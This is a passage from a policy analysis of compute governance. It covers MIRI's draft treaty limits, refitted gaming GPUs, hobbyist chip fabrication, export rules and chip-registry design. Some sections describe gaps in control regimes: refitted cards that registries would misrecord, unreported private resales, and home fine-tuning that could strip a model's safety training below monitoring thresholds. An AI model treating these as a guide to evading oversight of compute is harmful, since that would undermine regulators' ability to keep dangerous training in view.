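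MIRI's draft agreement counts a machine's total computing power, which avoids the problem of defining the machine. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text and says that the political will for it does not exist. No state has adopted the draft. Its definition of AI chips can include hardware that was not designed for AI but can be effectively repurposed. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents applies to chips that share a site, work together on a task, or have links between machines faster than 25 gigabits a second. If an RTX 5090 counts as a third of an H100, the limit is about 48 of them, which would cost more than $400,000 at current prices.

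The draft has looser rules for single chips. States would make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, and a single gaming card falls below that. Scher and colleagues considered registering every such chip and sale but left the idea out. They expected few loose chips to remain once states had catalogued the clusters, and they relied on whistleblowers to report new ones. This approach is reasonable for a treaty about large-scale training, but a state would learn almost nothing from it about who is running downloaded models at home.

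### Refitted graphics cards

Workshops in China replace the memory chips on Nvidia gaming cards with larger ones and resell the cards to people who want to run AI models. TweakTown's *RTX 4080 graphics cards with 32GB VRAM spotted* describes this as an established part of the country's second-hand market, which is no longer limited to one-off repairs. The cards are also sold abroad. Niederste-Berg, in *Modding der GeForce RTX 4080*, found a refitted RTX 4080 Super on eBay for €2,199. TweakTown's *Chinese AI, cloud firms add VRAM to RTX 40 series GPUs* and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs* give prices for the 48-gigabyte RTX 4090D, a version of the RTX 4090 for the Chinese market.

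| Card | Original memory | Refitted memory | Reported price | Where sellers offer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti | 11 GB | 22 GB | About $500 | eBay |
| RTX 4080 | 16 GB | 32 GB | About $1,480 | Goofish, a Chinese resale site |
| RTX 4080 Super | 16 GB | 32 GB | €2,199 | eBay |
| RTX 4090D | 24 GB | 48 GB | $2,500 to $5,470 | China |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 96 GB (claimed) | Under $4,000 | Alibaba |

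The last row is doubtful. It comes from an Alibaba listing, reported in Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba*, that priced the card at 65 per cent of an unmodified one. A seller who really had tripled the memory would have little reason to charge less than for the original.

Refitted cards are in demand because the alternatives cost more. Nvidia's own workstation card with 48 gigabytes cost $7,000 when a refitted RTX 4090D cost about $2,500. A refitted 32-gigabyte card can hold a model of about 60 billion parameters at 4 bits, up from about 30 billion on the original. But a dense model twice the size runs at half the speed at best, because the card's connection to its memory stays the same. Buyers get no warranty, and TweakTown warns that nobody knows how the cards will hold up under constant AI work.

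Other workshops rebuild gaming cards for use in servers. They move the processor and memory onto a thinner board with a different cooler, so that many cards fit side by side in a rack. Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090* describes a factory that stocked up before American export restrictions on that card took effect. The more recent Tom's Hardware article describes leaked video of workshops doing the same to new RTX 5090s, probably for data centres or AI laboratories. They may convert thousands a day, though that figure is the article's guess.

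Nobody has published a count, and one video is thin evidence for a national total. At 1,000 cards a day, the workshops would convert 365,000 a year, more than the roughly 280,000 RTX 5090s that could match a frontier training run if communication between them added no overhead. The trade may therefore matter a good deal to export officials, even though each refitted card in a private home is a minor concern. Some Chinese data centres also refitted their own RTX 4090Ds and sold them to the public when they had more capacity than customers.

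American export rules cover shipping a card abroad, so requiring a licence to refit one would be new, and a state that did so would have to find a great many small workshops. It would be better to regulate the processor, the only important part kept in every version of the rebuild. A refitted card could still be identified from a chip registry that recorded each processor's identity, but a registry with only the model name and its usual memory would list the wrong amount of memory for that card. This would weaken any limit that counts gigabytes by model.

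### What it takes to make a chip

Making a chip takes several stages, and each depends on outside suppliers.

The first is design. An engineer describes a circuit in software, which turns it into a drawing of every layer of the chip. To do this properly, the software needs a process design kit, a set of files from the factory that define which shapes the factory can print and how the resulting transistors will behave. In *Open all the way down*, Fustini names getting such a kit and the cost of manufacture as the two big obstacles to open-source chips. Access has become easier, and Hacker Fab's *HackerFab the opensource semiconductor fab* (2023) lists both open kits and open design tools.

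The factory then makes masks, plates that each carry the pattern of one layer. They are expensive and slow to produce, and changing the design means paying for new ones. In lithography, light shines through the mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. How finely the machine can focus that light limits how small the transistors can be. Chemicals or gases then etch away the parts the pattern left exposed, and other steps add new materials. The factory repeats the cycle for each layer and must line up every pattern with the ones beneath it.

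Small buyers struggle even to get supplies. Electropages' *Sam Zeloof's 1000 transistor DIY chip* (2021) mentions a liquid that costs $8,000 a gallon and that most suppliers refuse to sell in small quantities. Finished chips also need packaging, in which a machine connects the silicon to external circuitry with fine wires. For AI chips, packaging also joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Finally, the chips must be tested, since some on every wafer will be faulty.

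Faults become a much bigger problem as chips grow. If each transistor works or fails independently,

chance that a chip works = (chance that one transistor works)^(number of transistors)

Sam Zeloof, an American student who built a chip workshop in his parents' garage, made 15 chips of 100 transistors each and confirmed that at least one worked completely. If only one did, the formula implies that about 97.3 per cent of his transistors were good. At that rate, only about one in 580 billion chips with 1,000 transistors would work. His real yield may have been better, because he had not finished testing and faults tend to cluster. But an H100 has about 80 billion transistors, and for half of such chips to be perfect, no more than one transistor in 115 billion could fail. Manufacturers can tolerate more faults than this by switching off faulty sections, but their fault rate is still far lower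 than any private workshop's.

### What hobbyists and universities have made

Cass (2018) reported in *The High School Student Who's Building His Own Integrated Circuits* that Zeloof hoped to copy the Intel 4004, Intel's first processor, and perhaps to make small batches of chips for other hobbyists. His first chip, the Z1, was an amplifier with six transistors. The Z2, which followed in 2021, had 100 transistors.

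Some coverage overstated the Z2. Electropages called it a chip with 1,000 transistors, but Zeloof's account, *Homemade 1000+ transistor array chip*, explains that he made 1,200 transistors on one piece of silicon by making several copies of a 100-transistor chip. Hackaday's *The Zeloof Z2 Intergrated Circuit Has 100 Transistors* (2021) gave the correct number. The Z2 was a ten-by-ten grid for testing his process, so simple that he drew it in Photoshop. He started from factory wafers that already carried two of the layers he needed, so he did not have to use a toxic and explosive gas. His result shows what a skilled person can do with industrial materials, but it depended on industry more than the word "homemade" suggests.

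Hacker Fab, a project that began at Carnegie Mellon University in 2023, aims to let others repeat this kind of work. Hacker Fab (2024) set the goal of a complete workshop costing under $10,000 that could make 1,000-transistor chips. *A low-cost, open-source maskless photolithography stepper for microfabrication* (Gonzalez, Bourcart and colleagues, 2025; updated September 2026) describes the project's main achievement so far, a lithography machine that costs about $3,000. It needs no masks because a modified digital projector shines the pattern directly onto the silicon. A commercial machine of the same general kind costs at least $100,000.

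The project's machine can print lines 2 micrometres wide (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre). The team has used it to make hundreds of transistors, the smallest with gates, the parts that switch the current, of 5 micrometres. The gates are probably larger than the finest lines because the machine has trouble stacking very fine patterns reliably. The same paper's abstract claims alignment to within a micrometre, but its results give an accuracy of 5 micrometres. Teams at the University of Waterloo and the University of California, Irvine have copied the machine. The Waterloo team aims to make 10-micrometre transistors within 24 hours, according to the University of Waterloo's *Waterloo Hacker Fab*. By spring 2025, the Illinois group described in Illinois MicroTech's *HackerFab* had projected its first pattern onto a wafer.

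| Chip or project | Year | Smallest gate or process | Transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 4004 | 1971 | 10 micrometres | 2,200 |
| Zeloof Z1 | 2018 | Much coarser than the 4004 | 6 |
| Zeloof Z2 | 2021 | 10 micrometres | 100 |
| Hacker Fab at Carnegie Mellon | 2026 | 5 micrometres | Separate transistors, hundreds in all |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | "5-nanometre" class | About 80 billion |

A nanometre is a thousandth of a micrometre. The H100's figure is the name of a generation, not a measured width, but its transistors are still far smaller than the Z2's. The Z2 fits 100 transistors into 2.4 square millimetres. At that density, the H100's 80 billion transistors would cover 1,920 square metres, about seven tennis courts.

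If a hobbyist could shrink everything to the 2 micrometres that the Hacker Fab machine can print, the area would fall to about 77 square metres. The machine takes eight seconds to expose 0.6 square millimetres, so a single layer would take 32 years, and a modern chip has dozens of layers. The transistors would also be slow. Zeloof's took up to 10 nanoseconds to switch, and an H100 runs through more than ten clock cycles in that time.

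### Reprogrammable chips and shared foundry runs

People can create their own AI circuits without making silicon by using an FPGA, or field-programmable gate array. This is a factory-made chip full of small logic blocks and switches that its owner can reconfigure by loading a file. Engineers use FPGAs to try out designs and for specialised jobs that don't justify a custom chip.

This flexibility takes up space and slows the chip down. Large recent FPGA cards are rated at a few tens of trillions of 8-bit operations a second, about a hundredth of the H100's 2,000 trillion. The difference can be smaller for inference, where memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. A private buyer would usually get far more AI performance for the same money from a gaming card. FPGAs are awkward for regulators because a blank one is not an AI processor when a shop sells it but may become one later.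 A rule based on how the maker designed or marketed the chip would leave them out, though MIRI's definition, which can include repurposed hardware, might cover them.

The other option is a shared run at a commercial foundry, a factory that makes chips to other people's designs. Many customers put small designs on one wafer and split the cost of the masks. In 2023, Hacker Fab's slides listed a place on one such service, Tiny Tapeout, at $100.

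The money buys very little room. *Pure Silicon Demo Coding* (2025) describes a graphics display built from about 4,000 logic gates, with no processor or memory. The lettering used up so much of the chip that its designer had to give up storing the colours. If an 8-bit multiplier and its adder take about 500 gates, the same space would hold eight of them. At 50 million cycles a second they could do:

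8 units × 2 operations × 50 million = 800 million operations a second

An H100 does about 2.5 million times as many calculations as the small chip. This rough estimate understates the H100's advantage, because the small chip would have nowhere to store a model.

Universities and start-ups can get much better terms. The California-Pacific-Northwest AI Hardware Hub's *CXR MPW Shuttle* (2026) describes a shared run that the Hub is organising on a 28-nanometre process, with AI accelerators among the intended designs. The organisers award the few places by competition, and the target date for sending the designs to be made is 10 November 2026. Engineers from four American universities have also developed a layered prototype chip with the foundry SkyWater, as Penn Engineering's *Scientists and U.S. Foundry Achieve 3D Chip Breakthrough to Accelerate AI* (2025) reports. These projects are private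 in the sense that no government agency designed the chips, but they are hardly homemade. They produce prototypes, and the foundry knows everyone involved.

The foundry is also the best place for a regulator to intervene. It must have the complete drawing before it makes anything, so it could refuse a design or report the customer, a check that home-built computers don't go through.

### Where a state could control production

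Control is easier at the advanced end of the industry, where TSMC and ASML have few rivals. Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants probably run the process used to make most AI chips, and they count only two or three dominant makers of high-bandwidth memory. They acknowledge an exception in China, where an emerging domestic supply chain already produces some notable AI chips.

Lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory would be stronger control points than design software. ASML's lithography machines are enormous and hard to hide, and nearly every leading AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory. A handful of firms sell the design tools that professionals use, but software is easy to copy, and free tools already serve the small designs on shared runs. Current American export controls on AI chips and advanced chip-making equipment restrict what companies may send to other countries,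 and were not written with domestic hobbyists in mind.

Article VI of MIRI's draft would go much further, requiring international monitors to follow every new AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly until it reached a declared site. They would also monitor the production of high-bandwidth memory. A factory that the monitors couldn't track would have to stop making AI chips until tracking was possible. The draft would let the governing council, at first just the United States and China, cap total production.

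Sales of chips between member states would normally go ahead, but a sale of chip-making equipment would need the council's unanimous approval. Scher and colleagues justify the difference on the grounds that AI chips wear out or become outdated within a few years, while a factory can go on producing them for much longer, including after its government has left the agreement. If monitoring failed, their fallback would be to ban all new AI chips, which would also prevent useful AI services that need new hardware.

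Little of this would affect a garage workshop. The draft's category of advanced chips begins at 28 nanometres, and Hacker Fab's transistors are about 180 times coarser. The $3,000 machine could not make an AI chip, so it should also fall outside the draft's list of controlled equipment.

Article VIII is a greater threat to university work. It would restrict research into better fabrication of AI-relevant chips and the design of more efficient ones, and an international office would decide which projects states must monitor and which they must ban. For banned research, the ban would also cover teaching and publishing. The layered prototype from the four universities looks like a candidate for monitoring or a ban, since its purpose is to speed up AI. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that limits on computing power would fail if better methods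 kept reducing the amount needed. That argument is stronger for training algorithms than for chip design, because a better chip still has to be made in a factory that monitors can watch.

### What would have to change

Private fabrication would matter if someone found a way to make AI chips without enormous factories. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, treats this as speculative and unlikely in the near term. Chip making is among the most complex industrial processes ever developed, and new methods have historically taken decades to mature. The hobby projects are consistent with this view. Gonzalez and colleagues hope to get below one micrometre with better optics, which would be impressive for a $3,000 machine but still decades behind industry.

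Crude chips could also become more useful if AI needed less computing. Barnett cites estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. But gaming cards would become dangerous years before homemade chips did. An RTX 5090 sustained about 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s in the Puro training run, some 250,000 times the rate estimated above for the 4,000-gate chip. If compute requirements fell threefold each year, the gaming card would reach any given capability about 11 years before the homemade chip. If they fell sixtyfold, it would do so about three years before. Progress is unlikely to be that steady, but the gaming card would still get there first. Barnett expects rules based on computing power to become unworkable once a single consumer GPU can train a catastrophically dangerous model. Anyone seeking to train such a model could then use a consumer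 GPU instead of building a chip.

A state could change the incentives by making consumer GPUs very hard to obtain, but people would probably still turn first to the cards already in circulation. Barnett judges that tracking new production would be considerably easier than finding chips that companies have already sold. Refitting can also keep old cards useful for years. An RTX 2080 Ti from 2018, with its memory doubled, still sells for about $500.

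## Licences and thresholds: what would be controlled

No state appears to require a licence to own a graphics card or a home machine with several of them. The evidence is indirect. Sastry and colleagues' list of government measures includes no such licence, and writers who propose limits on owning hardware treat them as new. A search of every country's law might find an exception. The nearest limits on home computing are the restrictions some governments place on cryptocurrency mining, mainly to save electricity.

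### The rules in force

The main American rules concern exports. The Biden administration's "AI diffusion rule" of January 2025 sorted countries into tiers with different access to American chips, and the Trump administration soon set out to replace it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping some version of the tiers, with better terms for partners such as India, Israel and Poland and tougher action against smuggling to China. Either way, the rule depends on where a chip is going, so it doesn't cover someone who buys a card in an American shop and takes it home.

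Astral Codex Ten lists further American requirements from January 2026. Chipmakers must check who their customers are, and an outside laboratory must confirm that the chips are no faster than reported. Alexander describes the rules as part of a decision to sell certain chips to China, so they too seem to concern exports.

Other rules apply to the developers of very large models. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, which gives its developer extra safety duties. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recounts. In 2025 the state adopted a narrower law, SB 53, for developers who train models with more than 10^26 FLOP.

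Lawmakers like compute thresholds because developers can estimate a run's FLOP before it starts and officials can check the figure afterwards. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* says that a model's ability grows roughly in line with the amount of training, "with occasional surprising leaps", and that the most advanced models cost millions of dollars to train. At the speed the Puro team measured, four RTX 5090s would need about 380 years to reach the European threshold.

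### What a rule could control

A state that wanted to regulate private owners would have to choose what to regulate. That choice would determine who has to fill in forms and whether owners of ordinary computers have to do anything.

| What the rule covers | Who applies, and to whom | Who is exempt | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning a powerful chip | The owner, to a national registry | Owners of chips below a set speed | Scher and colleagues considered it and left it out |
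| Buying AI chips | The buyer, to the government | Buyers of ordinary phones and computers | Proposed in Plan A |
| Holding a large cluster | The owner reports to the state, and the state to an international body | Anyone with 16 H100-equivalents or fewer | Proposed in MIRI's draft |
| Training a large model | The developer, to a regulator | Anyone whose run stays below a set number of FLOP | In force in the EU; stricter limits proposed in MIRI's draft |
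| Making consumer chips | The manufacturer, to the government | Makers of chips that cannot train AI | Proposed in Plan A as a later measure |

A rule on ownership would apply to people who bought their machines before the law existed. A rule on purchases would exempt them, but it would also miss the many older cards that workshops still use. Shops would find a rule on clusters hard to apply because they know about a single sale, not what the buyer already has at home. Rules on training rely heavily on developers reporting themselves.

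A tax or quota on production would be simplest for private owners, who would pay more and have no forms to fill in. But it would not distinguish between uses, so someone buying a card for games would pay the same as someone buying it to train models.

### Eight chips or sixteen

The lowest limit in the main proposals comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. They suggest that international monitoring might begin when someone holds more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. These chips cost about $30,000 each, so the limit is around $240,000 of hardware, or about 24 RTX 5090s by computing power. Readers sometimes mistake it for a limit of eight gaming cards.

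MIRI's draft agreement doubles the limit to 16 H100-equivalents. Nvidia sells the H100 in servers of eight, so an owner could keep two servers without monitoring but not three. Scher and colleagues wanted a limit low enough to make it hard to split a dangerous training run among many small sites, and high enough that ordinary people would not break the rules. They also considered how hard it would be to find hidden clusters, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below about 100 chips. They present their numbers as guesses and say the limit might have to fall to eight.

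The draft measures a chip's speed by its Total Processing Performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bits per number

An H100 does 495 trillion such steps a second at 16 bits, which gives 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. At 8 bits it does twice as many steps with numbers half as long, so the result is the same. An owner therefore can't change a machine's legal size by running it in a coarser format. The limit for a cluster is 16 times the H100's figure, or 253,440. The 96 gaming cards that the Puro team ended up using come to about 32 H100-equivalents, twice the limit.

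The draft counts machines in different places together if they share a task, so the Pluralis-8B swarm, which peaked at about 29 H100-equivalents, would have been a covered cluster. Every covered cluster would have to be in a declared facility, a requirement that a network of private homes could hardly meet. Public training runs of that size would probably have to move into data centres.

Few individuals would be over the limit. For those who were, their government would have 120 days from the start of the agreement to locate and consolidate their hardware. Scher and colleagues expect that owners of small clusters might have to send their chips to a larger data centre and use them remotely. They don't consider this a heavy burden because cloud customers already work that way, although cloud customers have chosen not to own the hardware.

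### Limits on training

The draft limits training runs separately, so a machine could be legal to own and still be illegal to use for some purposes.

| Size of run | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban on training |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, for further training of an existing model | Ban on post-training |

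For a training run in the middle band, a developer's government would have to submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP to the coalition's technical body, a new international office. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only methods on an approved list. Scher and colleagues designed these rules for data centres, but the wording would apply equally to a house.

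The threshold for approval was set at 10^22 FLOP partly because hobbyists would not pass it by accident. That seems right for someone with one or two cards. But the Puro project took about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP and cost less than $6,900 in computing, so a small university team could easily need approval. INTELLECT-1, Pluralis-8B and Covenant-72B would all have needed it. Covenant-72B, the largest, used about half of the 10^24 FLOP at which the ban would begin.

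The ban would start just below the computing used to train the leading open models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues wanted a margin because better algorithms produce more capable models from the same amount of computing. They would rather have limited what a model could do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. The technical body could allow exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

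The separate limit on post-training is for models that already exist. In mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, many with public weights. Scher and colleagues accept that states can't stop people from using those, but think states could stop large modifications. But fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes only about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, a five-hundredth of the amount that would trigger monitoring. The draft would therefore not stop people from removing a model's safety training at home.

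States would also have to agree on what to count. Anthony Aguirre's essay Keep the Future Human proposes counting the computations that could have changed a model's output. Under that method, the total for someone who fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 at home would include all the FLOP of its original training. The MIRI draft counts only the new work on existing models, which is a much better rule for private owners.

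If delay posed a security risk, the head of the technical body could also change the FLOP thresholds or the cluster limit immediately, which could make a private owner newly subject to the rules. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto it there.

### Plan A's purchase rules and production cap

The AI Futures Project calls Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the plan would require chip factories, buyers of AI chips and the data centres that house the chips to register with the government and accept inspections. Buyers would need further permission to resell chips. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips and locate all existing ones.

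Alexander's example of a buyer is Google, but he gives no minimum purchase. Taken literally, the rule would require a hobbyist to register after buying one second-hand H100, while MIRI's draft would allow the same person to keep 16. Such buyers may exist, since one reader of Astral Codex Ten commented that they would buy AI chips for home use if they were anywhere near affordable. Exempting small purchases would solve the problem, but the limit would have to be low enough that a large buyer couldn't benefit from it.

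Plan A would leave today's phones and computers alone and cap consumer chips only if output seemed likely to double. It would use a cap-and-trade scheme, in which a government issues a fixed number of permits and lets manufacturers trade them. Alexander calls this a tax, and for the buyer it would work like one, because permits would raise the price of the device. But a tax fixes only the added cost, not output, so a state worried about the total computing power in private hands would have reason to prefer a cap, even though its effect on price is uncertain. Manufacturers could avoid the cap by selling redesigned chips that can't train AI.

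Alexander's mid-2030s date for the doubling is questionable, because it implies growth of only about 8 per cent a year. He writes that the price of a chip's computing power falls 30 per cent a year. If consumer devices improved even 30 per cent a year and sales stayed level, the total computing power sold would double in less than three years. The date is more plausible if the cap counts devices rather than computing power, and the plan would need to specify which.

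In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose the same economic tool for different reasons. They want to reward efficiency because the cost of computing has pushed out academics and small companies, and because AI's growing energy use harms the environment. Small users might well benefit, but the incentive would also encourage developers to find ways to train with less computing, so limits on hardware would go out of date sooner.

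Under Plan A, the United States and China would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, but would not search people's computers for old ones. Alexander accepts that the ban is a real loss of freedom. Of the measures in the three proposals, it would do the most to limit what people could run at home, though it includes no rule about home hardware.

### Whether a gaming card is an AI chip

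All these exemptions depend on separating AI chips from consumer GPUs. American export law separates them by intended use, with an exception for cards that their makers did not design or market for data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, has discretion over the exception.

IAPS estimated that a well-funded Chinese buyer could exploit the difference to assemble a supercomputer of hundreds of thousands or millions of consumer GPUs over ten years. It also estimated that better policy and enforcement could cut that number to about a third. The upper figures come from a scenario of massive investment that IAPS considered implausible, because imports on that scale would provoke new controls. It still expected the stockpile to be large enough to repeat GPT-4's training quickly. This is consistent with the speed measured in the Puro project, at which 300,000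 RTX 5090s would do GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP in about four days, ignoring communication losses.

IAPS nevertheless advised the United States to keep the distinction for now, because nobody had proposed a technical definition that chip designers couldn't get around. It also recommended denying the exception to any future consumer card that was highly suitable for large AI jobs, and asked manufacturers to make the two families easier to tell apart. The stockpile would probably have at most a fifth of the computing power of China's own AI chips, so the exception seems a tolerable weakness in an export rule. That comparison has little bearing on private owners, none of whom could buy cards on that scale.

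A rule for private owners would need a more precise definition, and the proposals disagree about borderline products. Alexander uses price as a rule of thumb. He notes that an H100 costs $40,000, so a cheaper device can't contain one. But Nvidia also sells desktop cards for AI work, many of which are within a factor of three of data-centre GPUs on most measures. One contributor to the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book expects a treaty to classify those cards as AI chips and control them, but concedes that top consumer GPUs are probably less than ten times slower than an H100.

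The MIRI draft defines AI chips as chips "designed primarily for AI computations", but its list of examples includes GPUs and NPUs, the small AI processors in many recent phones and laptops. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from others, and they rely on a cluster's total computing power to avoid drawing one. This works for the 16-chip limit but not for the provisions that apply to AI chips in any quantity. Those provisions would require states to track every new chip and give 14 days' notice of any transfer, and would bar owners from salvaging parts from a broken chip without permission.

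If gaming cards counted as AI chips, those clauses would cover second-hand sales between neighbours and most of the refitting trade. The drafters clearly don't want this. The commentary on If Anyone Builds It says the cluster limit should have little effect on hobbyists and that nobody would cross it with a few old gaming consoles. Scher and colleagues leave the precise definition of an AI chip to an unwritten annex. The simplest fix would be to exempt any chip below one H100-equivalent, the level at which the draft already calls for states to make a reasonable effort to monitor sales.

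### How long a fixed limit would last

Consumer hardware gets faster, so a limit that exempts everyone at home today will not always do so. A machine with four top gaming cards has about 1.33 H100-equivalents, a twelfth of the 16 that MIRI's draft allows. The time until a similar machine reaches the limit is:

years = ln(limit ÷ machine) ÷ ln(1 + yearly growth)

At 30 per cent annual growth, the answer is ln(12) ÷ ln(1.3), or about 9.5 years. At 40 per cent, it is 7.4 years. For the limit of eight that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, the figures are 6.8 and 5.3 years.

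The growth rate is uncertain. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of an earlier scenario by the AI Futures Project, assumes AI chips become 35 per cent more efficient each year. Consumer cards may improve more slowly, as IAPS expected the advantage of data-centre GPUs in training large models to widen from threefold in 2025 to fivefold in 2035. Combining the two estimates gives consumer growth of about 28 per cent a year and a period of ten years. Rising card prices could also delay the date for most people.

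The limit on single chips would affect home users much sooner. Top gaming cards have about a third of the computing power of an H100 and would pass one H100-equivalent in 3.3 to 4.2 years at the same growth rates. States would then have to monitor sales of high-end gaming cards, unless they raised the limit.

These calculations assume that a given amount of hardware stays equally dangerous, which is almost certainly wrong, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed. Scher and colleagues assume that it falls threefold each year, the lowest estimate Barnett cites, and conclude that the size of cluster a state must monitor would fall at the same rate. The table shows how soon a four-card machine would reach the limit if states lowered it from 16 H100-equivalents at that rate.

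| Yearly fall in computing needed | Home machines improve 30% a year | Home machines improve 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None (the limit stays at 16) | 9.5 years | 7.4 years |
| Threefold | 1.8 years | 1.7 years |
| Sixfold | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |
| Sixtyfold | 7 months | 7 months |

Growth in home hardware hardly matters when algorithms improve this fast. After three years of threefold annual cuts, the limit would be about 0.6 H100-equivalents, which one new top-end gaming card would exceed.

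The training thresholds would weaken in the same way. A model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today, enough for the draft to ban it, would take only 10^22 after a hundredfold improvement in training efficiency, and would need no approval. That improvement would take about four years if efficiency tripled every year, and about two and a half if it rose sixfold every year.

The table shows when a home machine could match what 16 H100s can do now, and Scher and colleagues think training on 16 H100s probably poses minimal risk. Some of the years in the table are therefore a safety margin, but nobody knows how many.

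Algorithmic progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, on its own cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar discovery would require lowering the threshold from 16 H100-equivalents to about two, perhaps with little warning.

### Whether to lower the limit

Barnett argues that a threshold works only if advanced models need large clusters and the models below it remain harmless. Better algorithms undermine both conditions. He doesn't expect anyone to be able to recognise the point of no return when it comes, and he classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can withdraw a method once researchers know it. A state that waited for proof would therefore act too late, so lowering the threshold early is safer.

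He also points out that if governments reacted only once a catastrophically dangerous model existed, they would have to monitor even small clusters, because a finished model needs only a few GPUs to run. They also couldn't be sure of deleting every copy, since the weights of a leading open model take up only about a terabyte, roughly the capacity of an ordinary laptop's disk.

The main argument against lowering the limit is that the rule would reach different people. At 16 H100-equivalents it covers companies, universities and a few rich individuals. At one or two it covers hobbyists, and below that gamers, most of whom have never trained a model. Scher and colleagues doubt that states could monitor consumer computers at all, and write that it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so". The evidence is also a poor basis for a schedule of reductions. A state that assumed sixtyfold progress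 when the true figure was threefold would be monitoring gaming cards unnecessarily within a year.

Scher and colleagues would rather slow the research. If the draft's ban on work that advances general AI capabilities succeeded, the limit could stay at 16 for much longer and ordinary owners would keep their exemption. The burden would fall on researchers instead. This is the strongest argument for the research restrictions, but it depends on states being able to enforce them in every country with capable researchers.

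Plan A takes almost the opposite approach and would require companies to publish the research behind their models, so that no single firm or country could get far ahead. Critics object that someone could then publish a method efficient enough to make a dangerous model on modest hardware, which limits on data centres would not prevent. Supporters reply that regulators would also slow algorithmic progress under the plan, and that most of this progress depends on large amounts of computing. If they are right, controlling data centres would also slow improvements in what people can do at home.

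Barnett's intermediate option is to adopt Rahman's memory limit before reducing the size of unmonitored clusters. That would gain time against large evaders and exempt gaming cards. It would not help if one gaming card became enough. The state would then have to know who owned millions of cards, most of them bought in ordinary shops.

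## Tracking chips from factory to owner

To track AI chips, a state would need a chip registry, an official record of which chips exist, who holds them and where they are. No state appears to keep one for privately owned machines. The most detailed plan is in MIRI's draft agreement, which would register only clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. No state has adopted it. American rules in force since January 2026 require checks on some buyers of AI chips, but only those in China and Macau.

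In an earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) preferred tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because developers can spread training over many sites but only a few firms make the chips. Officials would first locate every chip, at the factory or through declarations and inspections, and then keep track of each one for as long as it lasts.

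### One chip's life on record

Take an H100 under rules like those in MIRI's draft. The factory would make the first entry, reporting a serial number once the chip had passed its tests. Inspectors could check the factory's total against its supplies, because every H100 carries 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory:

chips the factory could have made = memory delivered ÷ memory per chip

If the memory makers reported delivering 8 million gigabytes, the factory would have to account for 100,000 chips. If it had registered 90,000, it would have to show inspectors the other 10,000 as unused parts or rejects. Rejects are the weak point because factories spoil many chips. Grunewald and Fist (2025) assumed that only 75 per cent of Huawei's chips survived packaging when they estimated the company's output in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper from the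 Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Inspectors would therefore have to count the broken chips as carefully as the good ones.

The chip next goes to a company that builds servers, and then perhaps through several distributors. Each firm would report what it received and what it passed on, so one firm's false entry would conflict with the next firm's. Under the draft, an international office would also approve each transfer in advance, and its inspectors could watch the transfer. Tracking would fail if a buyer was outside the scheme or hid who it was acting for.

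Nobody has to keep a complete chain like this today. Grunewald and Fist found that American chip firms often don't know where their products end up, and that the law gives them little reason to find out. Exporters commit a crime only if they break the rules wilfully. Officials can impose civil penalties without proving that a company knew of a violation, but are reportedly reluctant to do so.

If the first buyer runs a large cluster, the buyer's government would record the chips' location, type, number and serial numbers and the links between them, and would update the entry at least every 90 days. Inspectors could then compare the register with the chips in the racks. The rules are less clear for someone who buys a single H100 to use at home. The draft would track new chips until they reached a declared cluster, but it would also let people keep small numbers elsewhere, and it doesn't specify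 who would keep tracking those chips.

A private resale is harder to record than a shop sale because no business is involved. If neither the buyer nor the seller reports it, the registry still lists the old owner, and the error may go unnoticed until the chip turns up at a repair shop or in an inspection. The state could encourage reporting by holding registered owners responsible for their chips until they report a sale.

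After a repair or refit, the workshop would report the processor's own number and any change in memory. A false report would show up the next time someone read the number from the chip. Scher and colleagues also want the authorities to watch the repair trade as part of monitoring the black market, which would put honest workshops under suspicion too.

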